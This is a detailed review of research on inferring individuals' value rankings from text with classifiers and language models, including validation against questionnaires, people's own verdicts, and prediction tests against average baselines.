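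A better measure might count only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. Quiet participants may still deserve a follow-up, but a different one. Someone who has written one clear sentence about costs has little to correct, but asking her whether nature matters more to her than cooperation would supply missing information. Liscio and colleagues also suggest selecting the people who have the most ties in their rankings. They warn that their strategy is sensitive to outliers, so the model could learn from unrepresentative or careless answers.

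*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates someone's values from the survey questions answered so far, then picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the person's other answers. It stops when even the best remaining question would add little. On the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire, it stopped after 6% of the questions and kept 94% of the benefit of using all of a person's answers, compared with at most 42% for standard adaptive testing.

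This was also a simulation, using stored answers from American and British respondents. It still suggests that choosing questions well can save people a lot of effort. But the method needs answers from thousands of earlier respondents to the same fixed questions, which a council asking for free text about a new energy plan does not have.

### Language models as readers

RobBERT dates from 2020, and current language models can label values from a description of the task, without training on labelled examples. By some measures they match individual human readers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compared the two on 4,503 posts that at least four people had rated for Schwartz's values. A language model's ratings had a typical error of 1.45 against the average human rating, compared with 1.74 for individual annotators.

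Epstein and colleagues found that readers of such posts disagree a great deal, so any reader without strong quirks will give interpretations fairly close to the average. Those interpretations may also differ from what the writer meant.

A small model trained on labelled sentences can still do better than a large one given only instructions. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, tested how well models identify the 19 Schwartz values in sentences from news articles and political manifestos. A DeBERTa model with 184 million parameters, trained on about 45,000 labelled sentences, reached a macro F1 of 0.314 (the average of the F1 scores for the separate values). Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large (123 billion parameters) were given only instructions, and the best of them scored 0.241.

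All these scores are far below RobBERT's macro F1 of 0.63, but the task is much harder because it has 19 values instead of five, some of them very rare, and about half the sentences express none. Showing the three large models the whole document lowered their scores, while adding short explanations of relevant values raised them. Yeste and Rosso tested these models only without labelled examples. They also advise against using such labels to profile individuals, as a value ranking does.

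Newer models have done well on an easier task. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, choosing from Schwartz's ten. The 20 models that reliably gave usable answers put the reference value first 68% of the time and in their top three 89% of the time. The best, Gemma-4-26B, put it first 86% of the time, and Qwen3.6-27B was second with 81%. Two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of the texts. However, the dataset contains only texts on which two other models had agreed, so it probably has more clear cases than a consultation would.

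The errors in this study often went in one direction. The models mislabelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. Such a model might label a demand that everyone should have access to cheap energy as concern for one's neighbours. These errors do not cancel out over many people. Overall, the models' labels overstated the group of values that includes self-direction and stimulation by 4.9 percentage points.

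Labelling errors also differ between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mistook universalism for benevolence in 80% of cases, while Gemma-4-26B made relatively few such errors. If a council switched models between two consultations, its residents' values might therefore appear to change even if they hadn't. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* notes that researchers can use a hand-labelled sample to correct estimates for a whole group. This works because they need to know only how often each error occurs, but correcting one resident's ranking would require knowing which of her labels are wrong.

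Psychological theory can also be used to correct labels. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) adjusted a trained model's output so that it less often assigned values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle to the same sentence. This made the sets of labels more consistent with the theory but did not raise F1. If a resident says they are torn between opposite values, the more consistent set of labels would also be wrong.

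### Is finding a value easier than weighing it?

Most of this work measures whether a value is present in a text, but a ranking also requires knowing how important the value is. Two studies from 2026 measured both. The first, *Comparing Local LLM-Based Extraction of Stakeholder Values for Value Model Visualization* (van der Veek, 2026), is a bachelor's thesis at Delft. It used 20 conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a participant to reflect on their values in decisions about public safety. Two people identified eight values, ranked those present in each conversation and settled their differences by discussion. Three models then did the same task: Gemma4 (the small e4b version), Phi4-reasoning 14B and Qwen3.6 35B.

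The second study, *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), used 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, worries and families. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, picked the most prominent values in each interview, and a majority vote decided the top three. The models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-30B.

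| Task | Measure | Best model | Human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: which values are present | Kappa | 0.896 (Gemma4) | 0.924 |
| Conversations: order of the values | Weighted kappa | 0.570 (Phi4-reasoning) | 0.820 |
| Interviews: top three values in any order | F1 | 56.6% (Qwen3) | 58.2% |
| Interviews: top three values in order | Rank-biased overlap | 37.1% (Qwen3) | 52.0% |

Weighted kappa penalises large differences in rank more than small ones, and rank-biased overlap gives the most credit for agreement at the top. These measures differ too much to compare scores between rows, but each row uses the same measure for the models and the people. The best models were nearly as good as the human coders at finding values but much worse at ranking them.

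Van der Veek summarises the first row differently, with a kappa of at least 0.808 for all three models. This figure excludes the values that the model and the human coders both considered absent. Without those cases, the standard kappa for a yes-or-no judgement cannot rise above zero, so the calculation must have handled chance agreement in some other way, which makes the figure hard to interpret. With all cases included, the three models scored between 0.870 and 0.896.

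The material also partly explains these high scores. The chatbot had steered every conversation towards values, and even the human coders agreed with each other far more than the annotators of the Dutch motivations did. The interviews were less focused, and the experts agreed less, with a score of only 0.389 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two judges. On average, Qwen3 named about 1.7 of the three agreed values, compared with about 1.75 for an expert measured against the other experts and 0.9 for random guessing. All four models also named security much more often than the experts did.

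Both studies are small. With only 12 interviews, the 15-point gap in the last row could be partly due to chance. But the same pattern appears in both studies, and it fits Chetvergov and colleagues' finding that when a model's first choice was wrong, the reference value was usually its second or third.

This may be because a single phrase can show that someone cares about privacy, whereas its importance relative to safety may depend on emphasis spread over a whole conversation. Van der Veek suspects that the models match keywords without the understanding that a ranking requires. The human coders may also have shared ranking conventions that the models lacked. The models' rankings agreed better with each other (weighted kappa 0.62 to 0.70) than with the human ones, so the models may have been applying a different standard fairly consistently. A council therefore can't validate one model's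 rankings by checking them against another's.

Stronger models may narrow the gap. Neither study included the leading commercial systems, and van der Veek excluded them partly because a cloud provider could use the conversations to build value profiles of the participants. But among the models in the thesis, higher general ability did not guarantee better rankings. Phi4-reasoning's rankings were closer to the human coders' than Qwen3.6's were, although it scored much lower on a difficult science test.

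If finding values is the easier task, it makes sense to leave only that part to the software. The Delft methods already do this, since RobBERT finds the values and a formula weighs them using points and mentions. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, take the weights from the person instead. When a user asks for advice, a language model scores each of Schwartz's 19 values as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or central (1) to the question. The system multiplies each score by the importance the user gave the value in a questionnaire, and the two values with the highest products guide the answer. The software therefore doesn't have to estimate from a few sentences how much someone cares about a value, but the user first has to answer 57 questions.

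## Checks against questionnaires and the person's own verdict

The 57 questions that Poole and Jahanbakhsh put to users can also test software that estimates a person's values from their writing. If the same person fills in a questionnaire, the result should roughly agree with the software's estimate. Unlike the judgements of the two Dutch readers, the questionnaire adds evidence that the software has not used. Poole and Jahanbakhsh go further and treat the questionnaire scores of 959 Americans as those people's value profiles. Other researchers doubt that questionnaires should be trusted that much.

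### Essays and comments

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, gave 767 people three tasks in random order. Participants wrote for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, wrote for another six about everything they had done in the past week, and filled in the Schwartz Value Survey. Software then grouped words that tended to occur together in the essays into themes. It found 16 themes in the essays on values, such as religion, honesty and work, and 27 in the essays on behaviour, such as chores, gaming and travel. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

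The essays and the questionnaire agreed only weakly. People who used more religious words tended to score higher on tradition, but half of the 16 essay themes, including work, had no correlation of even 0.1 with any of Schwartz's ten values. The essay themes correlated with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, compared with 6 for the questionnaire. Boyd and colleagues concluded that questionnaires are "inadequate for painting an accurate picture of individual mental life".

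That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Participants also described their behaviour in an essay, which was scored by the same kind of word count. Someone who likes to write about family will do so in both essays, which creates a correlation that a questionnaire cannot have. The values essays also had 16 chances to match each behaviour, while the questionnaire had ten, and a correlation of 0.1 counted as a match. However, Boyd and colleagues also asked closed questions about recent behaviour, and the answers corresponded closely to what people had written. They found a similar pattern in the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users, although there the values and the behaviour came from the same posts.

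They illustrate their case with "Participant Z", who wrote about working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. In their view, Z's questionnaire shows no particularly strong values, while Z's essay scores far above average for work (4.76% of words, against a mean of 1.10%). But Z rated power 1.72 points below Z's own average on a nine-point scale, which is a fairly clear statement. The essay is only 84 words, so 4.76% is four words. Judging by the examples listed for the theme, these are "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", in "I try my best" and "hoping for the best".

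In *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) estimated people's values from 11.4 million comments by about 19,000 Reddit users. They trained a BERT model to recognise Schwartz's ten values in the comments, then recorded in each user's profile how often each value came up relative to the others. Like Siebert and colleagues, they assumed that people mention a value more often if it matters more to them.

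The hypothesis was that users with dissimilar profiles would disagree more often, but most of the 100 tests favoured the view that similarity made no difference. Only six gave reasonable support to the hypothesis, and five of those came from discussions of Black Lives Matter. This is only weak evidence against the profiles, because two people with the same values can still disagree about whether Brexit will make them poorer.

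Van der Meer and colleagues then replaced one profile in each pair with a self-report. Twenty-six people filled in the 21-item questionnaire and said whether they agreed with each of 22 Reddit posts. Most results became inconclusive. Even a clear result would not have validated the estimates, because the people who filled in the questionnaire had not written the posts, so nobody's estimated profile could be compared with their own answers. Van der Meer and colleagues call for a dataset that would allow this comparison.

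### Generative Psychometrics for Values

Counting words or mentions does not distinguish support for a value from opposition to it, a weakness that the labels in the Dutch consultation shared. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, propose a method that does, called Generative Psychometrics for Values. It has three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) turns each segment of a long text into short statements, which Ye and colleagues call perceptions. One example is "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities."
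2. A second model, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task, judges whether each perception is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes that value. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition, so it runs from −1 to 1.
3. The method averages a person's scores for each value.

If a blogger's text contains three perceptions relevant to tradition, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7, the blogger's score for tradition is 0.33. An advantage over counting mentions is that a value with no relevant perceptions gets no score, so its absence from the text counts as missing information rather than as a sign of low importance.

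However, averaging the scores ignores how often a value comes up. A blogger who praises tradition once, with a score of 0.9, ranks higher on tradition than one who praises it in fifty posts with an average score of 0.8. The method therefore measures how favourably people write about a value, not how important it is to them. Most people would write favourably about both nature and cost-effectiveness, but a council needs to know which they would put first.

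The second model classifies clear statements well. On 200 test items, it classified relevance correctly 90% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time. Ye and colleagues then applied the whole method to 791 blogs and tested the results in several ways.

The stability test compared 48,888 individual judgements with the same blogger's overall score for the same value, and 86.6% pointed in the same direction. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the overall score is the average of those same judgements. If every blogger supported every value in 87% of their statements, the result would be about the same, even though the method would have found no differences between bloggers.

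They also checked whether values close together on Schwartz's circle tended to go together in the blogs, and whether men and women differed as earlier research would predict. Both were broadly true. But these are patterns across many people, and could appear even if most individual profiles were inaccurate.

The most direct check on individual profiles compared them with scores from the *Personal Values Dictionary*, which counts value-related words. Its developers present it as a complement to self-report. For the four broad groups of Schwartz's values, the two methods correlated at 0.04, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, a correlation must reach about 0.07 to differ significantly from zero, and only the highest clearly does. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are not strong, but consider them evidence of validity because they are in the expected direction.

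They also give an example in which the dictionary wrongly counted "friendly" and "goal" as signs of a blogger's values, when the words described the student at the next desk. The weak correlations may therefore reflect flaws in the dictionary more than flaws in the new method. But if the dictionary is that unreliable, strong agreement with it would not have been good evidence for the method either. None of the checks used the bloggers' own accounts of their values.

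### A month of chats

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, compared estimates with the same people's questionnaires, but for only 20 participants. They were aged 20 to 29, had a wide range of cultural backgrounds, and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. Over about a month, each participant chatted with a language model that played a friend called Day, sending it an average of 159 messages on subjects from rodeos to academic pressure. Day's basic instructions did not mention values, but a second model that helped plan the conversations looked for people's motivations and values.

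Participants also filled in the 57-item questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro then predicted each participant's answers, giving reasons based on the chats. On the six-point scale, it matched the participant's answer exactly for 30.1% of items and came within one point for 63.6%. Random guessing would match about 17% exactly and come within one point at most half the time. For popular values, always answering 5 would do much better than random guessing, because 5 is within one point of 4, 5 and 6.

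The table shows six of the 19 values. Weighted kappa is high only if the model gives higher answers for the participants who gave higher answers.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Power: resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security: societal | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Face (public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
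| Self-direction: thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The model's answers for independence of thought were usually close to participants' own ratings but did not distinguish one participant from another. Probably nearly all participants rated this value highly, so high answers for everyone were nearly right. The model's answers for humility were close less often but distinguished participants better. The average kappa across all 19 values is about 0.25.

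The Spearman correlation between the model's scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. They calculated it for whole values and describe it as aggregated. A model can raise this kind of correlation by predicting what people generally value, such as kindness above wealth, so the figure may overstate how accurately it estimated each participant's own values. The percentages for single values are all multiples of 1/63, which fits three questions answered by 21 people, but only 20 took part.

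The model consistently overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition and power. It also confused feelings of shame with concern for reputation. One participant had told Day "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her a 6 for the importance of never being shamed. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she doesn't really care what other people think of her.

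Participants then compared two charts of their values without knowing which came from their questionnaire and which the model had produced from casual conversation. Fifteen of the 20 chose the questionnaire chart as the better representation, and five chose the model's. If they had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the questionnaire seems to have represented them better.

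### Which source should yield?

Some disagreements came from how people answered the questionnaire. A trade marketer who preferred the model's chart realised she had misread several questions about leadership. A marketing consultant thought Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the test again. A student of Korean literature hesitated over whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

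The questionnaire was also an unreliable standard for some values. Participants' answers to the three items on independence of thought hardly agreed (alpha 0.18), so no estimate could have matched them well. The model's answers were slightly more consistent, with a median alpha of 0.78 compared with 0.72 for participants. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and consistency is easier for a model that answers every question from the same chats.

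In other cases the model had too little evidence or misused what it had. It inferred that one participant cared little about wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It rated another participant's concern for nature at 2, while he rated it at 6. He had expected the model to infer this concern from his interest in meditation, but most readers would probably have missed the connection too.

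The clearest example concerns national security. A doctoral student had rated the importance of a secure and stable country a 5. The subject never came up in his chats, so the model gave it a 2 and explained that it was "not really something I think about". Silence is especially weak evidence that someone doesn't value security, since people in a stable country seldom have a reason to mention it. Yet the student accepted the model's answer: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

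He may have learned something about himself, but a person can value security highly without thinking about it. Yun and colleagues treat the case as an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own judgement. The student had sent 70 messages, fewer than anyone else in the study. He had chosen his questionnaire chart in the blind comparison, before he read the model's reasons.

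A historian's case is harder to settle. She rated caring for nature at 5, the model gave her a 2, and she saw some merit in the lower score: "I do care for nature a lot ... but I'm not doing much to contribute". The model's score may reflect what she does rather than what she values. If so, lowering her own rating would wrongly treat her lack of action as a sign that she had misjudged her values.

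When a person's answer and the model's estimate disagree, neither should always be the one to change. A person who misread a question should correct the answer, and a direct statement should override an estimate based on the person's silence about a value. To tell a correction from persuasion, researchers could ask the disputed question again before they show the model's answer. If the trade marketer changes her answer after only rereading the question, the first answer was probably a mistake. If the doctoral student changes his only after reading the model's explanation, the explanation may have persuaded him. Asking both again a month later would show whether the changes lasted.

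### Why people accept descriptions of themselves

It makes sense to ask people to judge their own estimated rankings, because they have information that no outside reader has. But people also endorse descriptions that contain no information about them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In its classic demonstration, published in 1949, Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then gave them all the same text, taken largely from an astrology book, as if it were their individual result. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

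Descriptions of values are vulnerable to the same effect. Most residents of Súdwest-Fryslân would probably feel accurately described by "You want energy to be affordable, but you would not sacrifice the landscape for it." A strict ranking is less vague because it has to put one of the two values first. But if most residents rank the values in the same order, a ranking that repeats that order will also seem personal to most of them.

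A model's explanations may also bias the person's verdict. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave sincere reasons for choosing photographs they had rejected. A language model can supply such reasons for them, written in the first person and referring to the user's own life. Yun and colleagues found that participants trusted explanations more when they were personal in this way, and that some changed their view of themselves after reading them. One participant was impressed that the model had inferred his concern for national stability from strategy games, reading about AI risk and plans for law school. The model's answer matched his own, but it could have given an equally plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

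This makes general approval hard to interpret. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. Participants also gave an average of 3.95 out of 5 to the statement that a graph of their conversation topics represented their values accurately. Yun and colleagues say that they measured perceived alignment, and that a persuasive explanation may have influenced it. They recommend that software show the reasons for and against its conclusion, its uncertainty, and the messages it relied on.

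### Opposite and random profiles

Yun and colleagues also ran a test with better controls. A language model answered five questions on each participant's behalf. One was about the responsibilities of the wealthy, and another was about whether community or individual freedom matters more. The participant wrote the other three as questions they would ask a potential friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" For each question, participants saw four answers without knowing their source and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them.

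The answers came from four personas. The first was based on the participant's chats, the second on only their questionnaire scores, and the third on random questionnaire scores. The fourth used the chats to construct a person with the opposite views. The percentages in the table are average ratings, rescaled so that 1 is 0% and 6 is 100%, not percentages of participants.

| Basis of the persona | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participant's own questions | Overall |
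|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Questionnaire scores | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random scores | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite of the chats | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

The opposite persona tests whether people will accept anything. They mostly rejected its answers, and some recognised it at once. One said, "I would never say things like this". But this is an easy test to pass, because the persona was designed to contradict them. Even so, some people liked both an answer and its opposite. The doctoral student gave both the top rating and said that they weren't contradictory.

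The random persona is a more useful control because it shows how much approval a pleasant answer gets when it uses no information about the participant. Its overall score of 51% corresponds to a rating of about 3.5, the middle of the scale. Two participants explained that its answers were "nice" or general enough to fit any values, much as the Barnum effect would predict. The chat persona's score of 77% is therefore best compared with 51%, a difference of 26 points.

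Not all of that difference comes from values. The chat persona also imitated the participant's writing style and used facts from the conversations, such as one participant's fear of heights. The rating combined agreement with the position and recognition of the style, because participants in the pilot had judged both at once. The questionnaire persona tests a value profile more directly, because it had only 19 numbers to work from and no chats to imitate. It scored only four points lower than the chat persona.

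The test lacked a persona with average values. Random scores can produce a strange person who is easy to reject, perhaps one who cares more about wealth than about their friends. A profile of the average participant would avoid such combinations. Because the participants were in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks, it might have scored close to the 73% of the individual questionnaire profiles. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of that 73% was due to information about the individual and how much to values common among similar people.

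The same problem affects another control, in which participants compared the questionnaire chart with its opposite and the model's chart with its opposite. Yun and colleagues made the opposite charts by reversing every score around the person's own average, so that a value two points above it moved to two points below. Since most people rate benevolence high and power low, most opposite charts describe someone who puts power far above the welfare of friends and family. Nearly anyone would prefer the original, even if it belonged to a stranger. Offering participants each other's charts would have been a stricter test.

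### Descriptions that people can edit

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, gave people more control over the result. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed 500 Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about how an AI model should respond to a difficult question they had picked, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what they paid attention to when making such choices, or asked for a story about a time they had lived by the value.

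The software then wrote a "values card" listing what the person attends to, such as whether they can help the girl find people with more life experience. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. People whose first answer sounded ideological felt as well represented as the others. When participants saw their card next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought their own card's position was fair.

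These are good results for a consultation, since people are more likely to accept its outcome if they recognise themselves in it. Klingefjord and colleagues also compared their process with one in which participants submit statements and vote on them, and theirs scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. But they did not have participants judge a random card or a stranger's card as a control.

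The 89.1% figure also cannot measure how well the software inferred anyone's values. Participants had answered its questions, corrected its draft and decided when to stop, so the final card was partly their own work and most of them could be expected to approve of it. Their changes to the first draft would be better evidence of the software's accuracy, though these would miss any errors that participants came to believe by reading the draft.

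## Prediction tests: individual profiles against the average

A person's verdict on their own profile may be partly a reaction to reading it. Researchers can avoid this by estimating a profile from some of what a person has said or done and using it to predict the rest, without showing the person the profile. But people have a lot in common, so a guess based on everyone else may predict a person's answers or choices just as well. An individual profile therefore has to predict better than the average baseline, which assigns the population's average ranking or answers to everyone.

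### A widely shared order of values

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, averaged the importance ratings of adults in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence came first in all three sets, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power came last. They then correlated each country's ratings of the ten values with the average ratings of the other countries in its set. For the 13 adult samples, the median correlation was 0.92 and the lowest, for Chile, was 0.80.

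Average ratings can correlate this highly and still show real differences. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values. Students cared more about hedonism and stimulation, for example, and teachers more about tradition and security.

These figures also compare groups, and averaging removes most individual differences. Suppose a quarter of the variation in a person's ratings follows the shared order and the rest is particular to that person. Two people's ratings would then correlate at 0.25, and one person's ratings would correlate with the population average at 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Yet the averages of two groups of 200 people would correlate at 0.985. Countries can therefore agree almost perfectly even if the average fits individuals only moderately well. The average probably does fit most people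 at the top and bottom of the ranking, since few put power above the welfare of those close to them.

The choice of average also affects the comparison. Black African samples tended to put conformity first, and the African student samples had a mean correlation of 0.94 with each other but only 0.73 with the worldwide order. Tailored profiles of Ghanaian students would therefore show a larger advantage over a worldwide average than over an African one. The Dutch consultation had no such baseline, and the fair one would be the average ranking of its participants.

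### Shared and distinctive agreement

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a single score for how well someone judges other people combines four components. One, which he called stereotype accuracy, is knowing how people in general answer each question. Another, differential accuracy, is knowing how one person's answers differ from other people's. The other two concern the general level of the ratings, such as whether the judge realises that somebody rates everything as important.

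*A More Complete Picture of Personality* similarly divides a profile into a normative component (the sample's averages) and a distinctive component (the person's deviations from those averages). Shared agreement is the part of the match between an estimate and a person that comes from the averages, while distinctive agreement is the match between their deviations. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, warns that the overlap between similarity and normativeness can confound research. If an estimate and a person both resemble the average, they will also resemble each other, even if the estimate contains no information about the person.

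Suppose the population ranks five values A > B > C > D > E, and one person ranks them B > A > C > D > E. Subtracting the population's positions from the person's gives deviations of +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for the rest. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these deviations and those of each estimate.

| Estimate | Spearman correlation with the person | Correlation of deviations |
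|---|---|---|
| A > B > C > D > E (the average) | 0.9 | undefined (no deviations) |
| B > A > D > C > E | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| A > B > D > C > E | 0.8 | 0 |
| B > A > C > D > E | 1 | 1 |

The average ranking and the tailored ranking B > A > D > C > E both score 0.9. Only the tailored ranking correctly puts B before A, which is where this person differs from the average, but it also wrongly puts D before C, a pair the average orders correctly. The tailored ranking is therefore better for learning what sets this person apart, but no better than the average for minimizing errors. The ranking A > B > D > C > E differs from the average only by wrongly putting D before C, so it misses what sets this person apart and makes more errors than either of the other two.

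The average baseline also suits some people better than others. Vader's *Cultural Normativity Index* develops a measure of how closely a person matches their society's average, including in values. Researchers could use it to report results separately for people far from the average, who have the most to gain from tailoring.

### Predicting which values a person sees in a text

Epstein and colleagues also used their participants' ratings of 5,211 social media posts to compare several ways of predicting how a person would rate a post.

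| Source of the prediction | Average Spearman correlation with a person's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Consensus of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

They tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people agreed relatively well. To personalise its predictions, they also asked every participant the same 25 calibration questions, each of which shows a post and asks how strongly it reflects one value. They chose the questions in four steps:

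1. In a preliminary study, 51 people rated 30 posts for all 19 values, which makes 570 combinations of a post and a value.
2. The researchers subtracted the average rating of each combination, leaving only the disagreements.
3. They used principal component analysis to find patterns in the disagreements. The 25 largest patterns accounted for 86% of the variation.
4. For each pattern, they took the combination that was most extreme in it and made it a question.

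A separate random forest for each value then combined a person's 25 answers with the tuned model's ratings of a new post. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees.

This is a clever way to choose questions because step 2 removes whatever an average could already predict. The disagreements were complicated, since describing 86% of the variation took half of the 50 patterns that 51 people can produce at most. The questions also miss some values, including humility, even though personalisation changed the predictions for humility more than for any other value.

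Personalisation accounts for less than half of the 66% gap that Epstein and colleagues emphasise between the personalised model's correlation and the correlation between two people. The tuned model makes the same prediction for everybody, which makes it the best available average baseline, and its correlation is already 0.294. Personalisation raises this by 0.040, or 14%.

Even that may overstate how much 25 answers would help with a new user. The researchers set aside posts rather than people for testing, so the forests had already trained on each participant's ratings of roughly 17 of their 30 posts. Few people give the same 25 answers, so the answers could identify a participant and link them to those earlier ratings. The forests also trained on 3,000 posts, compared with 600 for the tuned model, so the extra training may explain part of the gain. Giving the forests another participant's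 calibration answers would show how much of the 0.040 gain depends on having the right person's answers.

The model predicts which values a person sees in a post, not which values the person holds. Someone can see tradition in a post about a church wedding without caring about tradition. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. But they found no such link for the other 11 values, so the values a person sees in posts are a poor substitute for direct evidence of the values they hold. Calibration questions may be more useful for adjusting annotators' labels, since annotators also differ in what they see.

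Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tested how well a language model could predict the values that individual readers find in a text. Five computer science students labelled 50 motivations from the Dutch consultation for sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and 20 values based on Schwartz's. Llama 3.1 8B then predicted each student's value labels. Its average F1 was 0.217 with no information about the student, and 0.24 when the prompt included the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for the same motivation. Adding the student's labels for similar motivations raised it to 0.32 with five labelled motivations in total and 0.35 with ten, but it fell to 0.33 with 15. Giving the model only one kind of label, such as emotion, did not help.

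This is a big relative improvement, but the baseline was a model given no examples, not the average student. Labels from any of the five students might have helped the model. The method also needs the student's own labels for the motivation, such as sentiment, so it can't predict how someone would read a text they have never seen.

The students' agreement about values was barely above chance (kappa 0.014), so an average of the other students' labels would probably have predicted any one student's labels poorly. That seems to favour individual profiles, but people also disagree when they label inconsistently, and no profile can predict an inconsistent label. The best score, 0.444, was for the student who knew the most about value theory, and Dobrinoiu and colleagues suggest this knowledge may have made the student's labels more systematic. Having all five students label the same motivations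 again a month later would show how much of their disagreement is stable enough to predict.

### Predicting answers from written value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful test in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. One language model reads some of a person's past answers and lists values and beliefs the person may have. A second model, Gemma 2 9B, uses the list to predict the person's other answers. The researchers trained the second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half. They also trained a version with no information about individuals, which learned how people in general answer each question and is therefore a proper average baseline.

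The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three datasets: an American opinion survey (OpinionQA), judgements of whether comments are hateful or toxic, and judgements of whether conversations with a chatbot are toxic (DICES).

| Information about the person | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 |
| All demographics | 61.0 | 70.7 | 71.6 |
| Profile written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
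| Best match among eight shared profiles | 60.8 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| One past answer | 53.9 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| Up to 4 past answers | 58.0 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Up to 8 past answers | 60.0 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Up to 16 past answers | 61.4 | 75.5 | 77.0 |
| Up to 32 past answers | 62.3 | 76.3 | not tested |

Individual profiles predicted more accurately than the average in all three datasets, by about four to eight percentage points. Demographics improved accuracy only on the opinion survey, where most of the gain came from political ideology, which alone raised accuracy to 59.2%.

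Sorensen and colleagues also report that profiles keep more than 70% of the usable information in past answers. They measure information by how much it increases the probability that the model gives to the person's actual answer:

information = average of log p(answer, with profile) − average of log p(answer, without profile)

For OpinionQA, the gain was 0.117 with the profile and 0.158 with the past answers, so the profile achieved 74% of the gain from the past answers. A gain of 0.117 means the probability of the correct answer rises by about 12% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 56%. The profile therefore keeps most of the useful information in the past answers, but even the past answers leave most of the uncertainty about a person's next answer unresolved.

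The highest figure, 94%, comes from a fourth dataset, ValuePrism, which has no human raters in this experiment. The researchers instead treated each value, right or duty in it as a person, and a list of values naturally summarises a "person" who consists of a single value. The figures for the three datasets of real people are 71% to 76%.

A poor profile can make predictions less accurate than having no profile. When Gemma 2 27B wrote the profiles instead of Gemini, accuracy on DICES fell to 69.9%, below the average baseline's 71.8%. DICES has only 160 raters, and half were used for training, so the second model may have learned to rely on phrases that were of little use for predicting new people's ratings.

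A compromise between the average and individual profiles is to have people share a small number of profiles. Sorensen and colleagues took 100 profiles at random, searched for the eight that together best predicted everyone's answers, and assigned each person the one that fitted best. This worked at least as well as individual profiles for OpinionQA and DICES, but for hate speech it kept only 46% of the usable information, compared with 76% for individual profiles. Shared profiles therefore seem to be enough when people fall into a few types, such as liberals and conservatives in a survey about politics.

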